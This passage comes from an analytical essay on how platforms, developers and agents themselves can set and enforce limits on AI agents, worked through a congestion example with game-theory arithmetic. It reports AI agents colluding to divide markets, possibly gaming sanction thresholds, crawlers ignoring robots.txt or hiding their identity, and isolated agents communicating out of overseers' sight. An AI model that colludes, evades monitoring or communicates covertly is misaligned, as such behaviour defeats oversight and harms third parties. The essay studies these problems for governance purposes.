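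The banks also have a business to protect. US checking accounts pay an average of 0.1 per cent interest, and Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* warns that agents could soon move household cash automatically to accounts that pay 3.3 to 5.0 per cent. This prospect put pressure on bank shares in September. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest. In an interview quoted in Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*, Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm blocks outside agents because it wants "control over authentication and the experience". Authentication is a security matter, but a brokerage also has a financial interest in controlling the experience.

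### Do these limits prevent a collective loss?

Neither Amazon nor the banks have claimed that agents crowd one another out, which is the problem a limit on the connector would address. Their blocks apply regardless of the number of agents. Schwab was blocking attempts by the major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, far too few to slow down a brokerage. Dimon mentioned thousands of agents, but the danger he described was that each might misbehave.

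One can still make a collective argument for both blocks. Each shopper may be right to let an agent skip the advertisements, but if everyone does, Amazon loses revenue that helps pay for the store. It might then charge more for delivery, and shoppers could end up worse off than they were with the advertisements. But sellers who spend less on advertising might also lower their prices. Without evidence on which effect is larger, the argument does not justify a ban.

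The argument about deposits is more serious. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, warns that if every household used agents in this way, banks could lose much of the low-interest deposits they lend out, which he calls a problem for the whole financial system (quoted by Orth in *Apollo*). A household with $10,000 in a checking account would earn an extra $320 to $490 a year by moving the money. If the household also has a $200,000 mortgage, a rise in the mortgage rate of about 0.16 to 0.25 percentage points would cancel that gain (author's arithmetic).

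But a household with savings and no debt would still gain, so this would not be a Braess-like loss. Much of what the banks lose is interest that their customers gain. A sudden rush of withdrawals, however, could cause banks to fail and hurt people who had moved nothing. A daily cap on how much money agents can move would deal with that danger while still letting customers earn more interest. As far as public statements show, the banks adopted their blocks to keep accounts secure, and any protection against a rush is a side effect.

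Security therefore explains the banks' limits better than a collective loss does, but the business interest is hard to rule out. Amazon's business interest looks stronger. If Amazon were concerned only about security, it could admit agents that identify themselves and meet a published standard, and advertising would hardly be a main subject of the talks.

### Whose welfare counts

A rule-setter can also harm others with a restriction that helps every agent. In the Cournot game, a cap of 27 units raises the two sellers' joint profit from 2,592 to 2,916, so it is an excellent restriction as measured by worst-equilibrium welfare. But the buyers pay 66 per unit instead of 48, and their consumer surplus, the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, falls from 2,592 to 1,458. The sellers gain 324 and the buyers lose 1,134, so total welfare falls by 810 (author's arithmetic).

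If the sellers' agents voted on the cap, they would adopt it unanimously, and economists would call the result a cartel. The cap works in the same way as the connector ban, but the two affect people outside the game differently. The ban gets the invoice agents' users their own work back sooner, and nobody pays a higher price for it. The cap lowers output, which leaves the buyers worse off, and they would be left out if only the sellers were counted.

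Competition law draws a similar distinction. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement between competitors that does nothing but limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements to limit production, but it exempts those that improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and some competition remains.

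Suppose the developers of the invoice agents agreed to keep them off the connector. With 4,000 agents at work, every user would finish 15 seconds sooner, so the developers could argue that consumers benefit. A permanent ban would be harder to defend than a daytime ban, which would do the same good without slowing users down at night. This argument would not support an agreement on prices or on how many customers each developer may serve. Joint limits are safest when they cover only the congested resource, the developers can show measurements of the loss, and the developers share no information about prices under the agreement.

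A platform that restricts agents on its own makes no agreement with a competitor, so it faces the rules on dominant firms rather than those on agreements between competitors. Several large retailers would run a greater legal risk if they decided together to keep Muse out. Maynard reports that Citi, Schwab and Bank of America adopted limits in the same week as JPMorgan. Similar decisions do not prove an agreement, and a security risk common to all the banks could explain them.

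Systems for identifying agents can also shut out competitors. Srinivasan warns of a new "cartel" if only agents approved by a few identity providers can use the web. She suggests simple registration and exemptions for small developers, and wants competition authorities to monitor how platforms use these systems. A quota enforced by signature could exclude a hobbyist's agent without benefiting anyone, because a single agent adds almost nothing to the congestion.

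### Agents that write their own laws

The agents themselves could set the restrictions, since they know what they need and directly experience the consequences of a bad rule. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested how well language models govern themselves in a simulated fishery.

Five agents fished the same lake for up to 12 rounds. After each round's catch, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needed seven fish a round. An agent that caught fewer drew on its savings and starved if they ran out. Every agent could gain by catching more now, but if they all did, too few fish would be left to breed.

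In the governed runs, the agents discussed the state of the lake after fishing, and each could propose a law written as a short computer program. A law might cap catches, fine an agent, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group. The software tested each proposal on a copy of the simulation and gave the voters a summary of its effects. Laws that won a majority took effect automatically and stayed in force. In the ungoverned runs, the agents could talk but could not make laws.

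Rehm ran eight models from four providers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times under each set of conditions. The lake came in three versions. In the abundant version, it held 100 fish, so the agents could take 50 a round indefinitely and needed only 35. In a tighter version, its capacity fell to 65, and early surpluses were just enough to cover the later shortage. In the fatal version, its capacity fell to 56, so the lake could eventually supply only 28 fish a round.

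| Version of the lake | Intact survival without laws | Intact survival with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Rehm counts a community as intact if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves. When fish were plentiful, communities stayed intact in 30 of 40 runs with the power to make laws and 21 of 40 without it, a gain of 22.5 percentage points (author's arithmetic). The gain is promising but uncertain. If laws made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 3.5 per cent of the time, or 21 per cent after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. Five of the eight models did better with laws, and one, Mistral Small 4, did worse.

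Under fatal scarcity the gain disappeared. Only one of 40 runs counted as "intact", and in that run the community passed a law that removed four of its five members. The run still counted as a success because agents that the others vote out do not count as starved.

Laws that removed a named member made up 16.9 per cent of the agents' proposals in all three versions, but only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed. Catch limits made up 46.6 per cent of proposals, and about a third of them passed. Limiting everybody's catch was enough for the abundant lake, but at the fatal lake somebody had to go without.

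Starting with money made this choice much easier. When the community began the fatal version with 100 units in a common treasury, 11 of 40 runs ended intact, and ten of these kept all five members. The lake's eventual shortfall is seven fish a round, so the treasury could cover it for about 14 rounds (author's arithmetic). Letting the models reason longer also produced 11 intact runs, but the community had removed at least one member in each of them.

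Whoever designs the ballot can influence which laws pass. Rehm took a law that one model had written, changed when it would remove a member, and put it to voters again. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the agent that would be removed at once, and 55 per cent when the removal lay in the future and the preview named nobody. Many voters who backed the delayed version described the removal in their own words, so they had not overlooked it. On a real service, the platform would probably design the ballot, so self-government by agents would move only some of the power away from it.

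Votes on the connector should be easier than votes on the fatal lake, because a ban excludes nobody in particular. All 4,000 agents prefer 65 seconds to 80, so they should all vote for the ban if they compare the two outcomes correctly. But 2,001 agents could do even better for themselves by barring only the other 1,999 from the connector. The majority would then finish in about 60 seconds and the rest in 75. The average would be 67.5 seconds, longer than under a ban for everyone (author's arithmetic). Requiring every law to be a uniform restriction would prevent this.

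Rehm's communities had only five members, and each agent represented only itself. Agents that work for users would have to vote in their users' interests, and people without agents would have no vote, even if the restrictions affected them. The fishery does not include such people. It has no fish buyers, for example, whose prices could rise if the agents agreed to catch less.

### Making a rule correctable

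Every rule-setter in the table can make mistakes, so the people a rule restricts need some way to challenge it. They should at least be able to see the reasons for it. Amazon's message to Muse users cites its conditions of use but doesn't explain why the rule exists. The connector's operator could publish a reason that is much easier to check, such as "above 3,000 agents, the connector makes every job slower", with the measurements behind it. If the services have become faster since then, a user can point this out.

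Someone also has to decide on a rule. Maynard reports that some shops turn agents away by accident because their old bot defences react to automated buying. Staff at such a shop may not know why a customer's agent failed at the checkout, and the customer has nobody to complain to until someone takes responsibility for the setting.

The rule-setter should hear from the people it restricts before a rule takes effect, or soon afterwards in an emergency. Amazon did approach Meta before the block, but shoppers and small developers have no part in a conversation between two large companies. In the connector case, a hearing would let the operator learn about the user whose local tools take ten minutes per step. The operator cannot see this problem in its own traffic data, because someone still working locally sends it no requests.

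Language models also seem to give weight to procedure. In another of Rehm's tests, agents voted on a law that removed one of them. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when voters read a note saying that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law provided. It fell by only 10 points when the note said that the removed agent would not survive.

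An appeal should go to somebody other than the rule-setter. Appeals can be slow. In the Perplexity case, the appeals court ruled nine months after Amazon sued, and its ruling settled only the temporary order. During an appeal, the rule-setter can exempt the user who complains. One exemption from the connector ban does the other agents little harm, but the ban would have no effect if all 4,000 users got one, so the number of temporary exemptions needs a limit.

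The ban should also expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it, and any renewal should require a new test with and without the ban. This applies even to a daytime-only ban, because an upgrade to the services could make the ban harmful. JPMorgan could do something similar by naming the safeguards an agent would need before it could pay a bill and setting a date to review them.

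## Keeping agents and their owners from defecting

The ban on the connector works only if most agents obey it, yet every agent would gain by breaking it. When all the others obey, each shared service takes 20 seconds, so an agent with a private connector finishes in 40 seconds instead of 65. If d of the 4,000 agents defect, defectors take 40 + d/100 seconds and obedient agents take 65 + d/200 seconds, the same times as under a quota of d.

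An agent always saves time by defecting, although the saving shrinks from 25 seconds for the first defector to 5 for the last. Obedient agents remain better off than with no ban until 3,000 others have defected, when they take 80 seconds, the same as without the ban. Until then, cheating by others gives an obedient agent no reason to want the ban lifted, though the agent could still save time by defecting too.

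A few defectors do not harm the group as a whole. The first saves 25 seconds and delays the other 3,999 agents by a total of about 20 seconds, and the average job takes longer than under full obedience only when more than 1,000 agents defect (author's arithmetic). Whoever enforces the ban does not need to catch every breach, as long as the number of breaches does not keep growing.

### How large a penalty has to be

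Suppose the rule-setter catches a breach with probability p and imposes a penalty as bad for the agent as S seconds of delay. Obeying is the better choice, whatever the others do, if p × S is more than 25. If the rule-setter catches one breach in 20, the penalty has to be as bad as more than 500 seconds of delay. That is more than $5 for a user who values a second at one cent, and more than $20 for a user in a hurry who values it at four cents (author's arithmetic).

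Smaller penalties can still deter some agents. An expected penalty deters as many agents as an equally long delay on the connector would, so an expected penalty of 20 seconds leaves 1,000 defectors and one of 5 seconds or less deters nobody (author's arithmetic). An expected fine works much like a toll. If it averages 25 cents per breach, ordinary users obey the ban, while urgent users keep using the connector and pay the fines.

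### Threatening to end the ban

The rule-setter could instead announce that a single breach will end the ban for good. An agent that breaks it then gains 25 seconds on its current job and loses 15 on every later one, because everyone goes back to taking 80 seconds. Let δ be the weight the agent gives to its next job relative to the current one. Obeying is at least as good as defecting if

15 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 25

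which means that δ must be at least 0.625 (author's arithmetic). An agent that does hundreds of jobs a day should easily care that much about the next one, so impatience is not the main problem.

The threat of ending the ban is a weak deterrent when there are thousands of anonymous agents. One breach slows every other job by about 0.005 seconds, which nobody would notice. If the rule-setter waits for a visible slowdown before ending the ban, a single agent's breach will almost never cause it to end.

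Each agent also has to trust all the others. If the chance that another agent will end the ban is above 37.5 per cent in every round, even an agent that cares equally about all its future jobs does best to break it now. With 3,999 others, the risk is that high if each of them breaks the ban, deliberately or through a software fault, about once in 8,500 jobs (author's arithmetic). Because the rule-setter cannot tell who broke the ban, the punishment falls on everyone. After a breach, the agents that had obeyed the ban would want it restored, so they have little reason to believe that the rule-setter would carry out the threat.

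### Laws that agents have no reason to break

Early research on social laws assumed that agents obey them. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) dropped that assumption and studied which laws two agents would follow if each judged its actions by their worst possible result. A law is stable if no forbidden action guarantees an agent a higher payoff than the permitted ones do when the other agent obeys. All permitted actions must also guarantee the same payoff, since an agent would otherwise ignore the worse ones.

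A law that leaves agents some choice can be stable when no exact instruction would be. In Tennenholtz's example, two agents can each invest in A, B, C or D. If one agent has to choose A, the other can profit at its expense by choosing D, and if it has to choose B, the other can profit by choosing C. But D does badly against B, and C does badly against A. If the law only forbids C and D, neither agent knows whether the other will pick A or B, so choosing C or D is risky.

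The ban on the connector is not stable in this sense. A defector needs about 40 seconds however the others split between the two services, while an obedient agent can only be sure of finishing within 85 seconds, or within 65 if the rule-setter assigns half the agents to each service. Random inspections can make the ban stable. An agent that always assumes the worst expects to be caught if it defects, so with assigned services a penalty equivalent to 25 seconds is enough, however rare the inspections are (author's arithmetic). Agents that judge by the average outcome would need the much larger penalties calculated above.

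Tennenholtz also proves that some games have no stable law, and that finding one is NP-complete in general, though practical when one agent has far fewer options than the other. So a rule-setter often cannot choose prohibitions that make enforcement unnecessary.

### An experiment with sanctions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested sanctions on language models, though for collusion rather than defection. Two firms, each run by a model, played many rounds of the Cournot game with two products. In an earlier study of this game by Lin and colleagues, models divided the market without communicating directly, each firm largely taking over one product.

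The new experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash to run pairs of firms. Both firms used the same model in three pairings and different models in the other three. Each of the six pairings played 15 times under each of three sets of rules, for 90 runs per set of rules.

Under the first set, nothing restrained the firms. Under the second, their instructions included a notice that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and holding back output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. Under the third, a program checked the public sales figures and imposed sanctions according to published rules. It began with a warning, then took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a firm's profits for the round, and as a last resort suspended the firm. Firms that stopped specializing could earn credits to reduce their fines. Each round, every firm received a notice of its own status and its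 rival's.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Published sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The categories depend on how much the firms specialized and how concentrated each product's market was, compared with the Nash equilibrium. If the written prohibition had no effect, a gap in severe collusion at least as large as the one in the table would still occur nearly half the time (author's arithmetic). With GPT-5 Mini, average collusion was higher with the prohibition than without it. The sanctions reduced collusion in all six configurations.

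The threat of sanctions alone was not enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings and 427 fines in total. Many firms apparently changed course only after a penalty, so a rule-setter who copies this design should expect to use sanctions often.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a two-firm market is a narrow test and that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. Gaming would be hard to see in their results because the program penalized mostly what the experiment measured. Two firms that kept prices high without specializing could appear to have reformed. The notices also advised firms to diversify and told them how many more rounds of good behaviour would bring relief. No version of the experiment gave this advice without the fines, so some of the improvement may be due to the advice.

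The experiment did not remove an option, and its sanctions broke up cooperation between two firms, whereas sanctions for using the connector would have to sustain cooperation among 4,000 agents. Two firms with public sales figures are also much easier to monitor. The result most likely to carry over is that a written prohibition is weak when obeying it leaves the agent worse off.

### Penalties have to reach the owner

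A penalty cannot cost an owner more than a new identity does, because the owner can abandon the old account and open another. If a new account costs 10 cents, no fine or suspension will deter a breach that saves the owner 25 cents, even if the rule-setter catches every breach. One solution is a refundable deposit that the owner loses if caught. If the rule-setter catches one breach in 20, the deposit has to be more than $5 to deter the same breach (author's arithmetic).

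AI agents can change identities especially easily. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that a developer can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost. If a platform sanctions one model, its developer might release a version that differs by 1 per cent and has a clean record. Nobody has settled how different an agent has to be to count as a new one.

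Limits and penalties therefore work better when applied to the owner than to each agent separately. Suppose the penalty for using the connector is a suspension from both shared services, so that the agent has to do both steps locally. Its jobs then take 90 seconds, 25 more than if it had obeyed. If the rule-setter catches one breach in 20, only a suspension of more than 20 jobs will deter an owner with a single agent. But if an owner uses the connector for 100 agents at once, the rule-setter has a 99.4 per cent chance of catching at least one. Suspending all 100 for two jobs each would then be enough (author's arithmetic). This would not work if the owner could register the 100 agents under 100 different names.

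### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth, the protocol that lets operators sign their agents' requests, makes false names harder to use. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) explain that the operator publishes its public keys at a standard web address and each request includes their location. The June version of the same draft, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), requires the signature to cover the website's address and include creation and expiry times, so a copied signature cannot be used on another website or after it expires.

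Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. The Internet Engineering Task Force has since replaced Meunier and Major's draft with its own version, but the protocol is not yet a finished standard.

Some large companies already use Web Bot Auth. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* (2026), OpenAI signs requests, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore signs them by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai can check signatures. In August, Lumar still described the protocol as "niche on the open web". CHEQ, which sells bot detection, reports that Google began signing in June 2026, but NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes* notes that only part of Google's bot traffic is signed.

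An agent's signature may identify a company other than the owner whose behaviour matters. Cloudflare distinguishes bots that work for one company from agents that work for many different users. If 1,500 of the invoice agents ran on one developer's servers and used its key, the shared services could not tell from the signatures which user had broken the ban. Suspending the key would punish all 1,500. The services would have to require users to log in as well, or make the developer responsible for policing its customers.

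Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) notes that an agent with a valid signature can still do things the website does not want. Agents also need a reason to sign, and according to CHEQ, Shopify provides one by letting signed agents qualify for higher rate limits. The operator of a signed agent therefore has something to lose if the agent breaks a rule, unlike an anonymous operator.

### How well AI crawlers obey robots.txt

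The robots.txt files on websites show what happens when a rule has no penalty. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied visits by 130 self-declared bots to websites at Duke University in early 2025. On one busy site, they replaced the file every two weeks with a stricter version. The first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second limited most bots to one folder, and the third barred most of them from the whole site. The table gives the share of each bot's behaviour that complied.

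| Bot | 30-second wait | One folder only | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Average over types of bot | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots obey strict robots.txt rules less often than mild ones. The averages fit this, but the scores are hard to compare. A bot that visits slowly anyway will pass the 30-second test without reading robots.txt, and a bot that came only once counted as compliant. ClaudeBot was an exception to the trend, obeying the stricter rules better than the mild one. The large differences between bots are more convincing, although some of the disobedience may come from other programs using a well-known bot's name.

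The study also found that fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked robots.txt within a week. A daytime-only ban on the connector would not work in robots.txt, because most of these agents would not check the file often enough to know when the ban applied.

More recent figures come from TollBit, which helps websites charge bots for access and so benefits if people think robots.txt is failing. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26 per cent of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 violated robots.txt, about four times the earlier share. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) puts the figure at about 15 per cent for agents that fetched pages in Europe in the first half of 2026. The two figures cover different kinds of traffic, so they do not show a trend.

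Both figures could be too low, because some bots hide their identity. *terms.txt* (2026) cites an August 2025 report in which Cloudflare documented Perplexity fetching pages from websites that had barred its declared crawler. Perplexity used crawlers that did not identify themselves and kept changing networks.

If 15 per cent of the invoice agents ignored the ban, there would be 600 defectors. Obedient agents would take 68 seconds per job and the average job would take 64.7 seconds (author's arithmetic), so the ban would still work well. But it would be risky to count on 85 per cent obedience, because an invoice agent that obeys the ban loses more than 20 seconds on every job, whereas a crawler that skips a page can usually find another.

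### Monitoring

An operator can estimate the number of defectors without identifying them. An obedient agent uses one of the two shared services per job, and a defector uses both. If 4,000 jobs produce 4,600 requests to the services, 600 agents are defecting (author's arithmetic). To identify them, the services would have to compare records to find invoices that went through both.

Monitoring only the official channels can miss communication between agents. In August 2026, the research organization METR reported that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

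Insiders can reveal things that are not in the records. Idowu and colleagues suggest adapting the leniency programmes that competition authorities use against cartels, in which the first member to confess escapes punishment. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. If somebody were selling a private connector, the rule-setter could offer immunity to the first customer who reported it, so the seller would have to worry that any customer might do so.

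Monitoring also produces false accusations. Suppose 50 agents are defecting, and the check catches all of them but also flags one honest job in 100. It would accuse about 40 honest agents along with the 50 defectors (author's arithmetic). If a rule-setter immediately banned every flagged agent, almost half the bans would fall on honest agents.

### Graduated sanctions

Penalties that start small and grow with repeated breaches limit the damage from such mistakes. *Deliberative Curation* (Steven Johnson, 2026) proposes that AI agents sharing a knowledge base face warnings first, then rate limits, then loss of privileges, and finally a ban. The paper's simulation did not test these penalties, so the case for them rests on argument and on experience with human communities.

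Many agents do not remember earlier sessions, so a warning may have no effect on an agent's next job. Johnson therefore wants the platform to enforce sanctions itself, for example by blocking the agent's access, and to let agents and their operators look up their current status. The collusion experiment avoided this problem by repeating each firm's status in its instructions every round. An owner remembers a fine even if the agent does not, which is another reason to notify the owner.

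Faulty agents need different treatment from dishonest ones. Johnson suggests telling them apart by the pattern of their errors. Random mistakes point to a software fault, while consistent ones that serve some purpose suggest intent. A faulty agent would go into quarantine, where it has less influence and its breaches do not count towards a ban. The quarantine would have a time limit, since an owner could otherwise call every breach a fault and never repair the agent.

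Strict sanctions can also discourage useful behaviour. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may avoid legitimate cooperation if they cannot tell what is forbidden. In the invoice example, an agent might stop using the shared services altogether to avoid a false accusation, and then take 90 seconds per job. The rule-setter should therefore state exactly which combination of services it forbids.

### When sanctions cannot deter

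Penalties do not deter owners who have nothing to lose. Someone who needs to process a single invoice will not care about a suspension, and a rule-setter cannot fine an owner it cannot identify. Technical prevention is the better choice in such cases. Websites seem to be moving in this direction. TollBit reports a 336 per cent increase over a year in sites that block or redirect AI bots.

Prevention can work even if it is imperfect. Suppose the checking service refuses invoices that have been through the shared extraction service, but a defector can disguise the file to get past the check. If the disguise takes more than 25 seconds, using the connector no longer saves time. This kind of barrier deters both urgent and ordinary users because it takes up their time, whereas a fine has to be four times as large for an urgent user as for an ordinary one (author's arithmetic).

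### When a developer drops a limit

Developers have the same incentive to defect as their customers' agents. Suppose four developers each supply 1,000 of the 4,000 invoice agents, and all have agreed to keep their agents off the connector. The table shows what happens as they abandon the agreement one by one (author's arithmetic).

| Developers that have dropped the limit | Seconds for their customers | Seconds for everyone else |
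|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 |
| 1 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 | 60 | 75 |
| 3 | 70 | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | – |

The first three developers each speed up their own customers' jobs by dropping the limit. The fourth does not, since its customers' jobs take 80 seconds either way. But those customers can see that other people's agents finish in 70 seconds, and they may leave unless their developer drops the limit too.

Suppose instead that only one developer drops the limit and all the users move to it. Everyone then takes 80 seconds, and the developer could cut this to 65 by bringing the limit back. But a rival without the limit could then win users in the same way. If the others kept the limit, a developer with more than 2,500 of the 4,000 agents would only slow down its own customers by dropping it (author's arithmetic). It could still be tempted to drop the limit if it feared losing customers to a faster rival.

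### When a platform drops a limit

A platform that owns the crowded service is in a better position. Suppose there are 8,000 agents and two platforms, each with its own pair of shared services, and only one platform bans the connector. Agents move between the platforms until both are equally fast. The platform with the ban ends up with 4,600 agents and the other with 3,400, and every job takes 68 seconds, compared with 80 if neither had a ban (author's arithmetic). The stricter platform gains users because they benefit from its rule themselves.

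This advantage disappears if both platforms draw on the same scarce resource. Suppose two booking platforms offer tables at the same restaurants. If one lets an agent hold three tables at once, its users get more choice, but users of both platforms find fewer free tables. The platform with the stricter rule then loses users and still has fewer tables to offer.

Websites face a similar problem with AI crawlers. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare says small sites must choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find. If only one site blocks crawlers, it may lose readers to the others.

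### Standards, liability and law

A common standard removes the advantage of defecting only if ignoring it brings some disadvantage. A standard file format needs little enforcement, because an agent that uses another format cannot communicate. But an agent that ignores a standard limit on the connector finishes sooner, so that limit has to be enforced. The shared services could do this by admitting only agents whose developers keep to the limit.

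Liability removes the advantage of defecting if a developer has to pay for the delay it causes. In the example with four developers, the first to drop the limit saves its customers 15,000 seconds per round of jobs and delays everyone else by a total of 15,000 seconds, so it would gain nothing if it had to pay compensation. The second would save its customers 10,000 seconds and delay others by 20,000. But a user delayed by five seconds loses only about five cents per job (author's arithmetic) and would have to prove whose agents were responsible. A claim on behalf of all the users, based on the services' own records, would be much more practical.

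A law also removes the advantage of defecting, unless users can switch to a developer the law doesn't cover, whose agents use the same services. Lawmakers can prevent this by regulating the services instead of the developers, since a foreign developer's agent still has to send its invoices to those services.

Everyone can benefit when agents move to other services. Suppose a second pair of services, just as fast as the first, opens abroad and allows the connector. If the ban at home remains, 2,600 of the 4,000 agents move there, and every job takes 52 seconds instead of 65 because the agents are spread over twice the capacity. The ban now does harm, since every job would take 40 seconds without it. But if the foreign company merely resells access to the original two services, the move doesn't reduce the load on them. Once all 4,000 agents use the connector through that company, every job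 takes 80 seconds again (author's arithmetic).
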